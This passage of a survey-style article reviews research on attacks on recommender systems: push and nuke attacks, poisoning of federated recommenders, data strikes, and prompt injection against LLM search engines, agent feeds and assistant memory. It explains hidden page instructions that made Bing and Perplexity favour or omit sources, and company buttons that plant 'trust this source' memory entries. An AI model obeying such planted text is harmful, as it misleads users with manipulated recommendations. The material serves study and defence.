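When the attacker instead used the account most similar to the viewer's, pushes succeeded on every method except SVD and NMF. Moosleitner and colleagues concluded that the neighbour and cluster methods are easier to attack than matrix factorisation. NMF is an exception because it resisted every push but not the simplest nuke.

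The comparison between push and nuke attacks is weaker than it looks. The pushed film had a single rating of 3 and had to climb into the top ten of 1,682 films, while a nuke had to move its target only ten places, so the definitions favour nukes. The paper is also inconsistent about which film the nukes attacked: in one passage it is the film at the top of the viewer's list, and in another it appears to be the same obscure film as in the pushes. A site that keeps only one rating per person for each film would ignore 99 of the 100 repetitions.

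The advantage of an active account is consistent with other work. Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, studied "power users", people whose ratings have an unusually strong influence on what others are shown. He found that fake users modelled on them could significantly change predictions and top-N lists on film and music data, even when the fakes equalled 5% or less of the user base. Choosing the people with the most ratings was the most efficient way to find power users to imitate.

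Such an account gets its influence from its other ratings, so in principle it can either push or nuke a target. The size of the effect would still depend on where the target starts, as it did for Lam and Riedl. Seminario's results also weaken Lam and Riedl's advice to prefer item-based systems, which he found vulnerable when each fake profile pushed several targets at once.

### How real people respond to false votes

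All these experiments add false ratings to a stored dataset, so they don't capture how genuine users react to the altered predictions. Lam and Riedl mention an earlier study in which people tended to rate items toward the prediction a recommender showed them, whether or not it was accurate. If that happened after an attack, genuine users would add to the damage in both push and nuke attacks.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether upward and downward manipulation have different effects on a news site where people vote comments up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 and included 101,281 comments. The researchers gave 4,049 randomly chosen comments one false upvote as soon as they were posted, gave 1,942 one false downvote, and left the rest alone.

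A false upvote made the next voter 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. A false downvote had no lasting effect on the average score. MIT News reported that it attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the two responses cancelled each other out.

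This evidence suggests that genuine users reinforce push attacks and resist nuke attacks. The effect varied by topic, though, with false upvotes snowballing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". The sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the preference for positive votes was specific to the site.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit with about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments. A program voted each one up, voted it down or left it alone. Four days later, it recorded the score, excluding its own vote.

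| Site | What received the vote | One false upvote | One false downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues' news site | Comments | +25% | No lasting change |
| Reddit | Posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit | Comments | No significant change | −37% |

Downvotes on Reddit comments lowered final scores far more than upvotes raised them. Glenski and Weninger suggest this is because downvotes made comments less visible. The news site listed comments by how recent they were, so people could still see a downvoted comment and correct its score. Reddit sorts comments by their votes and by default displays only the top 200, so in a long thread one downvote can hide a comment from people who might have defended it. They couldn't test this explanation because they hadn't recorded each comment's position. The averages also depend heavily on a few very high scores. Most posts ended with a score of 2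 or less, and on some statistical tests the upvoted comments did differ from the untouched ones.

The Reddit explanation still matters for recommenders, because they decide what people see. When a nuke removes a film from someone's list, that person gets no chance to object to the false ratings, but a pushed film is visible, and people who watch it and dislike it may give it genuine bad ratings. So on a recommender, the correction that protected downvoted comments might work better against pushes than against nukes. Neither experiment tested this.

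Comment sites also differ from recommenders in that everyone sees much the same scores, while a recommender weighs each vote by how similar the voter is to the viewer. Voting on a comment takes a second, but rating a film honestly means watching it first. In the experiments, each comment received a single false vote, and Glenski and Weninger's program avoided concentrating on any one topic or author, while a real attack puts many false votes on one target. The experiments do show that genuine users' later behaviour can amplify or cancel the effect of a false vote, which replaying stored ratings cannot measure.

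### Comparisons on current models

Most recent attack research covers only promotion, including Zhang and colleagues' work on generative recommenders and *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026). Fujisaki and Yang measured both directions in 2026, but in a simulated rating system without personalised recommendations. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to use false ratings or behaviour to both push and nuke the same items on a current recommender.

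The closest comparison is a test on a recommender that reads text. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, had a language model rewrite parts of film descriptions to promote little-known films and demote popular ones. They report success in both directions, but their results table doesn't support this. Nine of the 18 promotion attempts moved the films up, but so did 16 of the 18 demotion attempts, and the other two demotion attempts lowered the films by 0.15 and 0.04 of a place. These figures are average positions and don't show how often a film dropped off the lists. The promoted and demoted films were also different, so even clearer results wouldn't have shown which direction is easier for a given film.

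Push and nuke attacks on a generative recommender may need different kinds of data. Viewing histories contain no negative ratings, so a nuke attacker would have to displace the target using histories in which other products follow the trigger item. How much data that would take is an open question.

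## Degrading the whole system

To make a recommender's lists bad, a non-targeted attacker has to change which items the system matches with which people. Nuking many items at once is a poor way to do this. If an attacker nuked a random tenth of a film catalogue, the average top-ten list would lose one film, and the film in eleventh place would take its place. Lowering the predicted rating of every film by one star would leave the lists unchanged, because the films would stay in the same order.

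Matrix factorisation makes those matches using hidden factors. A film ranks high on a person's list when its factors fit that person's, so the attacker tries to spoil the fit for as many films and people as possible. In *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) consider this harder than a push or a nuke, which only has to change the results for chosen items. They add that systems trained on clicks already cope with a lot of noise, so a few random false clicks make little difference.

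### Picking the most damaging fake users

*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems* introduced Infmix, which starts from a pool of possible fake users and keeps those that would do the most harm. Infmix has a generator and an estimator. The generator blends two real users' ratings that the attacker knows. If one gave a film 5 and the other gave it 2, a 70:30 blend gives the fake user a rating of 4.1.

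The estimator uses an influence function, which approximates how a trained model would change if its training data contained one more example. In its standard form, the change in the attacker's measure of harm, $A$, is

$$\Delta A \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla A^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $z$ is the candidate and $n$ is the number of training examples. $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how the candidate would push the model's parameters, $H$ describes how tightly the existing data constrains them, and $\nabla A$ gives the direction in which harm grows. A candidate scores high if it pushes the parameters towards greater harm where the existing data constrains them least. Without this shortcut, an attacker comparing 1,000 candidates would have to train the model 1,000 times.

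The surveys by Wang, Gao and colleagues and by Wang, Yu and colleagues both list Infmix, a method for choosing fake users, under system degradation, but its formula works for any measure of harm. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) includes a push variant in which the blended users give chosen items the top rating. Fang and colleagues had already used influence functions in a push attack to find the real users who mattered most for a target item.

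### Why so much of this research concerns federated recommenders

A federated recommender keeps each person's history on their own device. In each training round, the server sends the current item factors to a set of devices. Each device works out how the factors should change to better fit its owner's history and sends back only those changes, called an update. The server combines the updates, adjusts the item factors and starts the next round. The owner's personal factors never leave the device.

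This protects privacy, but it also gives an attacker more control. On an ordinary platform, a fake user can only click or rate, and the platform trains the model. On a federated one, an attacker who controls a device can send any numbers as its update, and the server can't check them against the data that should have produced them. Researchers call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the model is trained correctly on false examples.

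A federated system also limits the attacker, because each device holds only its owner's ratings. Li and colleagues' optimised attack needed everyone's. Yu and colleagues therefore ruled out most earlier methods and looked for attacks that a small number of devices could carry out with their own data and the item factors they receive.

### Training on the hardest examples

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *FedAttack*, changed only the examples. Devices in many federated recommenders learn from pairs of items, one that the owner chose ($p$) and one that the owner didn't ($n$). The device tries to make this loss small:

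$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(\hat{r}_p - \hat{r}_n), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\hat{r}_p$ and $\hat{r}_n$ are the predicted scores. Each step moves the chosen item's factors towards the owner's factors and the other item's factors away from them, by an amount proportional to $1 - \sigma(\hat{r}_p - \hat{r}_n)$. If the model already scores the chosen item 2 points higher, this term is only 0.12, because there is little left to learn.

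A malicious device scores all the items it knows about against its user's tastes. It labels the best matches as items the user rejected and the worst matches as items the user chose, then trains as normal. If the item labeled as chosen scores 5 points lower than the one labeled as rejected, the amount of adjustment is 0.99, about eight times as large as in the honest example. Training then moves the items this user would like best away from the user's tastes and the items the user would like least closer to them. People with similar tastes get worse recommendations too. Wu and colleagues argue that this works better than random errors because random errors largely cancel out, while these add up over many rounds.

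### Crowding items together

Yu and colleagues' method, ClusterAttack, falsifies the updates themselves. A malicious device sorts the items into $K$ groups with similar factors and finds the centre $c_k$ of each group. It then sends the update that most reduces the distance between the items and their centres:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j \in C_k} \lVert v_j - c_k \rVert^2$$

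Suppose there are two hidden factors, a viewer's are (2, 1), and three films belong to the same group. The attack has moved each film nine tenths of the way to the centre:

| Film | Factors before | Score before | Factors after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 2.0 | (0.63, 0.29) | 1.55 |
| B | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | (0.60, 0.31) | 1.51 |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | (0.57, 0.30) | 1.44 |

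The films are still in the right order, but the gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04. Honest updates shift scores a little in every round, and a shift of 0.1, which was once too small to change the order, can now put B first. The order within the group therefore becomes close to random.

Yu and colleagues found that the smallest $K$ doesn't always do the most damage. Fewer groups leave more items with similar scores, but a few devices can't pull a whole catalogue into one or two tight groups. Their attack adjusts $K$ while it runs, raising it when the items stop moving closer together.

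Both teams tested their attacks on MovieLens data from 6,040 people. They hid the last film each person had rated, ranked the entire catalogue for that person, and counted how often the hidden film appeared in the top five. They excluded the malicious accounts from the count.

| Attack | Recommender | Malicious devices | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | BERT4Rec | 1% | 5.50% | 5.11% | 7% |
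| FedAttack | BERT4Rec | 2% | 5.50% | 4.84% | 12% |
| FedAttack | BERT4Rec | 5% | 5.50% | 4.59% | 17% |
| ClusterAttack | Matrix factorisation | 0.5% | 3.55% | 3.00% | 15% |
| ClusterAttack | Matrix factorisation | 1% | 3.55% | 2.45% | 31% |
| ClusterAttack | SASRec | 1% | 10.81% | 6.55% | 39% |

BERT4Rec and SASRec are neural networks that predict the next item from the order of earlier ones. In the 5% test, about 300 malicious devices caused about 50 of the other 5,700 people to lose a correct recommendation. ClusterAttack did far more damage with about 60 malicious devices. The server picked 50 devices at random for each round, so only about two rounds in five included one of them.

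Cruder attacks did not degrade recommendations at this scale. When 1% of devices swapped the labels of chosen and rejected items, the matrix factorisation system's hit ratio rose from 3.549% to 3.561%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a little noise may have made the model more robust.

### Outvoting honest users on obscure items

In *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, a third team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported much greater damage by exploiting the fact that most items have few users. They named their attack Spattack, but it is different from the one in the *Spattack* paper discussed earlier, which promotes items to a subgroup of users.

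An operator can protect a federated system by taking the median of the updates instead of the average, so that a few extreme ones have no effect. When every device updates every number in the model, this works as long as fewer than half of the devices are malicious. In a recommender, however, a device sends meaningful updates only for items its owner has used. A game with 30 players gets 30 honest updates. If 100 malicious devices also send updates for it, the median will be one of theirs.

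Only popular items have enough interactions to be safe from this kind of attack. In a dataset of 3,753 users from the games platform Steam, 97% of the games had fewer than 200 interactions, so an attacker with 197 accounts, or 5% of the total, could outnumber the honest users on almost all of them.

Against a plain average, the attacker doesn't need a majority. If a single device sends the exact opposite of the sum of the honest updates for an item, everything cancels out and the item's factors stop changing. That requires knowing the honest updates, which a real attacker probably wouldn't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested attackers who know nothing and have all their devices send the same random numbers. The table gives the hit ratio for the top five with 3% malicious devices that can send updates for every item:

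| Dataset | No attack | ClusterAttack | Random numbers | Opposite of honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 people | 25.1% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 people | 31.2% | 30.3% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Steam | 57.3% | 42.6% | 1.4% | 6.9% |

These hit ratios are much higher than those in the earlier table because the test was easier. The system had to pick out the hidden item from among 100 random others rather than the whole catalogue, so guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. The attack that cancelled honest updates left the system hardly better than guessing on the smaller MovieLens dataset, and the random-number attack left it worse than guessing on Steam. Limiting each malicious device to as many items as a very active real user weakened the attacks somewhat but didn't stop them.

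On the same 6,040 people, ClusterAttack reduced the hit ratio by 31% with 1% of devices in Yu and colleagues' tests, but by only about 3% with 3% of devices in the table. Yu and colleagues' server used 50 devices per round, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a server that collects updates from everyone. The easier test, which uses a random sample of 100 films, may also hide some of the damage, because ClusterAttack blurs the order of similar films and the sample contains fewer close competitors. The share of malicious devices alone is a poor guide to how much harm an attack will do.

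In a test on Steam with 10% malicious devices, attacks that began late in training did less harm than those that began at the start. Cancelling honest updates stopped a partly trained system from improving, while sending random numbers made its accuracy fall sharply. A live service has usually been training for a long time, so the figures for the cancelling attack probably overstate the harm it could do there.

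These are small experiments on films and games. Whether an attacker can degrade a whole generative recommender is an open question, since *AlignPoison* tests only promotion. A centrally trained generative recommender doesn't accept updates from users' devices, so an attacker would have to rely on false histories alone.

### Damage as a side effect

Pushes and nukes also make recommendations slightly worse, because a pushed item replaces something the person would have preferred. Overall error barely changed in Lam and Riedl's experiments. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a similar result for a push by real fans, who reorder their playlists so that a music recommender suggests a chosen song more often. In simulations, this barely affected the recommender's accuracy, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as good as before.

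One push does little to the system as a whole because an item that reaches 20% of top-ten lists takes up only 2% of the places on them. But if 50 sellers each get an item onto 2% of lists, together they fill one place in ten, although none of them wants to harm the platform. The rest of each list would still be in a sensible order, whereas ClusterAttack disturbs the order throughout. An operator could also repair the damage from the pushes one seller at a time.

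### Withholding data instead of falsifying it

Users can also make a recommender worse by giving it less data to learn from. In a data strike, people withhold new data from a company or delete their existing data to press it for changes such as better privacy. A strike differs from poisoning because nobody adds false data.

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes on MovieLens with a matrix factorisation recommender. Strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the site as guests, so they saw films ranked by average rating. In a boycott, people deleted their ratings and stopped using the site.

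The usual accuracy measures ignore people who have left, so Vincent, Hecht and Sen devised one called surfaced hits. Suppose a person's test data contains ten films, four of which the person rated 4 or 5 stars. The system ranks the ten films, and its top four count as its picks. If the person rated three of those picks highly, the system has surfaced three of the four possible hits. The measure adds up hits across all users, and boycotters contribute none.

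With everyone's data, the system surfaced 77.4% of hits. Ranking films by average rating, with no personalisation, surfaced only 1.4 percentage points fewer, because people mostly rate films they like. Vincent, Hecht and Sen treated that gap as the benefit of personalisation and measured how much of it a strike destroyed. They argued that a small gap can be worth a lot of money, and cited an estimate that personalisation brings Netflix $1 billion. These are the results when a random 30% of users went on strike:

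| | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost, people who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Strikers lose the whole benefit. If they are typical users, their own losses account for about 30 of the 37 points lost on the larger dataset. That dataset contains many people with similar tastes, so the system can do without some of them. A strike by 77% of its users was needed to hurt the others as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller dataset.

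A 30% boycott in the smaller dataset cut surfaced hits from 77.4% to 53.9%, almost entirely because customers left. Losing 30% of typical users would lower the figure to about 54.2% even if recommendations for everyone else stayed just as good.

A strike by one group of users can do more harm to the rest of that group than to other users. When half of the women in the data went on strike, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. When people under 18 went on strike, the effect on others in that age group was nine times the effect on everyone else. But a strike by half of the artists made recommendations slightly better for the other artists, so organisers couldn't count on this pattern.

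Vincent, Hecht and Sen called a 30% strike realistic because surveys had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some point bought or avoided products for political reasons. The share who would join any one campaign is probably lower.

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares data strikes with data poisoning as forms of protest. A small group can have a large effect by poisoning data but only a small one by striking. But poisoning may take technical skill, involves deceiving people, makes the service worse for other users, and may break laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Withholding data faces few legal obstacles, although deleting old data depends on privacy law.

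The experiments support the point about group size, although their measures are too different for a close comparison. When 30% of the smaller dataset's users went on strike, the others lost a quarter of the benefit of personalisation, or about 0.4 percentage points of surfaced hits. When ClusterAttack used 1% of the accounts in the same dataset, the others lost nearly a third of their correct recommendations. But ClusterAttack needs a federated system and specialised software. An ordinary protester who lied about personal tastes would be doing something closer to label swapping. In Wu and colleagues' tests, label swapping by 5% of devices lowered BERT4Rec's hit ratio only from 5.50% to 5.33%.

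Poisoning can also turn into a data strike. If the company detects and deletes the false data, it still lacks the real data the protesters would otherwise have supplied.

### Real cases

All of these results come from simulations. Wang, Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 45 papers on poisoning recommenders, name no platform that an attacker set out to ruin. Wang, Yu and colleagues write that competitors often carry out such attacks but give no example. Wu and colleagues say only that competition between companies may be a motive, and the article they cite for this is about malicious insiders in cloud computing.

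Vincent, Li and colleagues list cases of people feeding false data to real systems. Campaigners filled the Google results for former US senator Rick Santorum's name with sexual content, Uber and Lyft drivers gave false information about their availability, and some people use software that automatically clicks on ads. The ad-clicking software comes closest to a non-targeted attack because it makes its users' click data useless regardless of the ad, but it affects advertising, not recommendations.

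The number of devices needed may be one reason for the lack of known cases. On a site with a million honest users, 3% malicious devices means about 31,000 of them. The smallest promotion attacks in *IndirectAD* used 0.05%, or 500 accounts on a site of that size. The strongest methods in this section also wouldn't work on a platform that keeps its data centrally, because an attacker there has no updates to falsify.

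The attacker may also gain too little from degrading the whole system. A company that ruins a rival's recommender shares the departing customers with every other competitor, whereas a seller who promotes a product keeps the extra sales.

Attacks that degrade a whole system could happen without becoming public. A platform has little reason to announce that attackers damaged its recommendations, and it might mistake a gradual loss of accuracy for a faulty update or a change in people's tastes. Outsiders can spot a push attack more easily because it leaves a particular item with suspicious ratings.

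Finally, an attack might fade before anyone recognised it. Wang, Gao and colleagues point out that new data may dilute the poisoned data as a system keeps learning, and that most studies measure only the immediate effect. An operator who noticed a sudden drop in performance could also restore an earlier version of the model without finding the cause.

If few attacks on whole recommender systems are publicly known mainly because they are costly and bring the attacker little gain, then such attacks are rare. But if the main reasons are secrecy and quick repair, some may have happened without becoming public. Only the platforms' own records could show which is true.

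## Promotion and suppression in recommenders that read text

Some recommenders choose items based on text about them. When someone asks an AI search engine for a camera, ordinary search software fetches a few web pages, and a language model recommends cameras based on them. Other recommenders use titles, reviews and pictures along with users' histories. An attacker can therefore change recommendations by writing about an item, with or without false ratings and clicks.

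Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should judge, so a model may treat a sentence on a product page as a request from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Claims on the page can also persuade the model by making the product look like the best answer.

Who feels the effect, and for how long, depends on where the text enters:

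| What the attacker writes | When a model reads it | Whose recommendations change | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions and web pages | While answering a question | Anyone whose question brings up the page | While the text stays online |
| Titles, reviews and pictures in training data | During training | Potentially everyone's | Until the operator retrains without them |
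| Posts in a feed that an AI agent reads | While browsing | One person's | While the agent's recent likes include such posts |
| Entries in an assistant's memory | In later conversations | One person's | Until someone deletes them |

Only text in training data is poisoning in the usual sense. Text placed elsewhere changes what a trained model reads. It also falls outside the usual definition of an attack, because a seller can rewrite a product page without fake accounts, and this makes it hard to distinguish from marketing. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, point out that traditional search optimisation encourages site owners to match their pages to what people search for. Text that matches a search also sways language models, even when its claims are false.

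Nuke attacks change the most when a recommender reads text. Clicks can't record dislike, but anyone can write that a rival's product is bad, and a language model may treat the claim as true. A non-targeted attacker would write text that makes the recommender's answers useless whatever the user asks. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* cites one such attack, which alters the prompt the recommender sends to its language model, but argues that outsiders normally can't access that prompt.

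### Raising one camera and lowering another

In early 2024, Nestaas and colleagues tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search engine, using 50 web pages they had built about invented cameras, books and news stories. They put the pages on their own site and asked the services to recommend something from that site, which kept the pages out of other people's results.

In one test, Bing always recommended both of two similar invented cameras. Once one camera's page contained a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Since that camera had already appeared in every answer, the gap arose only because Bing recommended the other one less often.

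The invented cameras also competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for the real ones. (One answer could recommend several cameras.)

A page can also affect recommendations of products unrelated to it. In one experiment, researchers put instructions on an invented news page telling Bing to promote a particular news provider and leave out all others. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on a product's own page. But in 80% of the successful cases Bing didn't mention the news page, so whoever benefited could deny involvement.

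The best evidence of suppression in an ordinary search concerns the researchers' own laboratory. They added a footnote to its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, claiming that this page was the only reliable source about the lab. They then asked general questions about the lab, whose main website ranked first in ordinary search results. These are the answers from models that had read the footnote:

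| Model, used through Perplexity | Answers | Answers that left out the main website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | 8 | 8 |
| Perplexity's default model | 8 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 2 |

Four of the five Claude answers that did cite the website warned readers not to trust it. Bing also left the website out, but usually without the footnote. The test was small, but it shows a nuke attack that needed no fake accounts or bad ratings.

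Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to lower a competitor's ranking in traditional search, apart from getting links to the competitor removed. They mention one indirect method, which is to promote the competitor with banned techniques so that it is penalised. With a language model, the attacker can criticise the competitor directly.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was adding protections to Bing, so the success rates describe the services as they were then.

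### Why every seller has a reason to manipulate

A seller's rivals can use the same manipulation. Nestaas and colleagues gave the search engines four competing listings and varied how many of them contained manipulation. A seller did better by manipulating, no matter how many of the others did. But when all four manipulated, every product got fewer recommendations than when none did, and Claude 3 Opus often recommended nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

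Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out the dilemma for two sellers of identical products who share a market worth 1. Manipulation costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one seller succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to $\beta$, because conflicting manipulation makes the answers worse and people stop trusting them. The example uses $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

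| Who manipulates | Formula for seller A's payoff | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $\frac{1}{2}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only A | $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2} - c$ | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Only B | $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{p}{2}$ | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Both | $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If B is honest, A earns 0.70 by manipulating and 0.50 by not. If B manipulates, A earns 0.35 by manipulating too and 0.25 by not. So A should manipulate either way, and so should B, and each ends up with 0.35 instead of 0.50. Together they lose 0.30, of which 0.10 is the cost of manipulating and 0.20 is business that disappears because the search engine has become worse. Neither seller wanted to harm the search engine, but their two promotion attacks have done some of the damage that a non-targeted attacker would aim for.

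The dilemma can break down if the damage is severe enough. Suppose manipulation always works and the search engine recommends nothing when both sellers try it, as Claude often did. A seller whose rival is already manipulating then gains nothing by doing the same, but still pays the cost of manipulation. Using manipulation to push an honest rival out of the market remains profitable, so a seller still has a reason to start.

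Sellers who compete month after month might hold back for fear of retaliation. Hu assumes that once one seller manipulates, both do so forever. Restraint then lasts only if sellers value next month's income, relative to this month's, at no less than

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - 2c}{p + (1-\beta)\,p^2}$$

In the example, $\delta^*$ is 0.57, but it would be 0.50 if manipulation always worked. A defence that cut the success rate from 100% to 50% would therefore make restraint harder to maintain, because retaliation would hurt less. Cutting the rate to 10% would remove the reason to manipulate, since the expected gain would only equal the cost. Hu also assumes that each seller can see what the other did. Hidden instructions are hard to see, which Hu notes would make restraint harder still.

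### How well the wording works

Hu takes one estimate of $p$, between 0.80 and 0.95, from the published results of StealthRank, an attack that adds a computed string of text to a product description. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) give reason to think this is far too high. In *GEO-Bench*, they retested texts that StealthRank had produced, using a different prompt and format and ten random orderings of the products. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 means rising from last place to first. On a ten-item list, that is a gain of about half a place instead of about two.

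Nimase and colleagues then compared 15 ways of changing a description, using 729 target items in lists of seven to ten. About 9% of the targets ranked first before any change. The main ranker was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model:

| Method | What the attacker has | Targets newly moved to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for better wording | Can submit lists to the ranker and see the results | 24% |
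| Strongest single rewrite | No access to the ranker | 22% |
| Computed text, three methods | The ranker's internal parameters | 0% to 10% |

The attackers with the most access did worst, probably because they had fitted their text to a prompt that differed from the test prompt. Persuasive writing carried over better to the test prompt. GPT-4o-mini was harder to influence than Llama. No method raised a target by more than about one place on a ten-item list. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the strongest current assistants.

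The dilemma remains even when the success rate is low. In Hu's formulas, a lone manipulator gains $p/2 - c$, where $p$ is the success rate and $c$ is the cost of manipulating. Asking a language model to rewrite a description costs almost nothing, so manipulation can be profitable even if it succeeds only a few percent of the time.

### Combining text with fake accounts

Two 2026 attacks alter both the item text and the user interactions in a recommender's training data. One of them, PUDA, is described in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* and targets recommenders that turn a person's history into a written prompt and have a language model name the next item. The attacker sees 20% of the genuine interactions and can send the recommender a limited number of queries. The attacker uses these to estimate the hidden prompt and train a substitute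 model for designing fake histories. A language model also rewrites the target item's title to resemble those of items the recommender often suggests.

VENOMREC, from Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, is for recommenders that also read pictures. Changing only the text or only the picture does little, because the model combines the two and the unchanged one keeps the item's meaning in place. VENOMREC therefore changes both together, so that the model's combined description of the target moves towards those of popular items in the same category. The attacker works through reviews and images from accounts under their control. This table shows how often the target reached people's top ten:

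| Attack | Dataset | Attacker's accounts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUDA | Amazon beauty | About 800 (2%) | 0.0105% | 0.0405% |
| PUDA | Goodreads | About 120 (2%) | 0% | 0% |
| PUDA | Steam games | About 600 (2%) | 0% | 0.0105% |
| VENOMREC | Amazon clothing | About 39 (0.1%) | 0% | 26.0% |
| VENOMREC | Amazon sports | About 36 (0.1%) | 0% | 17.5% |
| VENOMREC | Amazon toys | About 19 (0.1%) | 0% | 62.3% |

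On the beauty data, PUDA nearly quadrupled the target's exposure using about 800 fake accounts. Exposure was almost zero to begin with, so the increase is equivalent to reaching about 12 more of the 40,226 users. On Goodreads, the target reached the top 50 for 0.0657% of users, and a much cruder attack that only added stray punctuation to the title did just as well. The test was hard because PUDA's five targets were among the least popular items in each catalogue.

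VENOMREC, by Guan and colleagues, reports much larger effects, though it counts appearances in the top 20 instead of the top ten. The target appeared there for 58% to 88% of test users. On the clothing data, false histories alone put the target in 27% of top-20 lists. Adding separate changes to pictures and text raised this to 56%, and coordinating those changes raised it to 72%.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the unattacked system put the item a person actually chose in its top ten 22% of the time, which is very high for a catalogue of 23,000 clothing items. The test was probably easier than ranking the whole catalogue, so exposure in a real shop could be lower. Second, the attack altered the numbers the system had extracted from each image, whereas a real reviewer can only upload a picture.

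Guan and colleagues describe ordinary recommendations after the attack as comparable to those before it. That holds for clothing, where top-ten accuracy fell from 22.3% to 22.0%. For toys, it fell by about a twelfth, from 22.4% to 20.6%, a noticeable side effect for an attack meant to promote items.

### Steering the feed of an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents run their social media accounts, so the "user" whose likes train the feed is itself a language model. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, tested whether an attacker could steer such a feed. Their simulated platform compares the text of each post with the user's profile and with the agent's five most recent likes:

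$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to profile} \times (1 + \text{average similarity to recent likes})$$

The attacker knows the user's profile and plants a series of posts. The first ones closely match the profile, and later ones drift away from it in small steps. When the agent likes an early post, similar posts score higher. For example, suppose a planted post with a similarity of 0.68 to the profile and 0.9 to the recent likes scores 1.29, while an ordinary post with similarities of 0.80 and 0.6 scores 1.28. The planted post ranks higher even though it matches the profile less closely.

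Xing and colleagues used 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores. They tested six language models as the agent, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 pro. On average, the planted posts furthest from the user's profile first filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds. Between 48 and 69 planted posts reached the top 100 even though their match to the profile would not have put them there, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these.

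The planted posts made the feed drift without being especially appealing. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro liked them about as often as the ordinary posts that best matched the profile. The feed also drifted in tests with OpenClaw, an agent that people already run on their own accounts.

The feedback from likes may not explain all of the drift, because the platform also removed each post the agent had liked, so the best matches gradually ran out and weaker ones took their place. But the feedback does play a part, since the later planted posts appeared sooner when the researchers gave likes more weight in the score.

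This is a push with many target items and one target user. It also degrades that user's recommendations, as a non-targeted attack would, because half the feed no longer matches their interests. Other users' feeds stay the same.

### Companies planting recommendations in assistants' memory

The attacks above come from researchers, but Microsoft (2026) found companies doing something similar for profit. Many AI assistants now store facts about a user in memory and draw on them in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different attempts, by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, to plant a favourable entry in that memory.

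The companies had hidden the requests behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the person's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. All the companies were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Tools for adding such buttons are freely available, which probably explains how the practice spread to so many industries.

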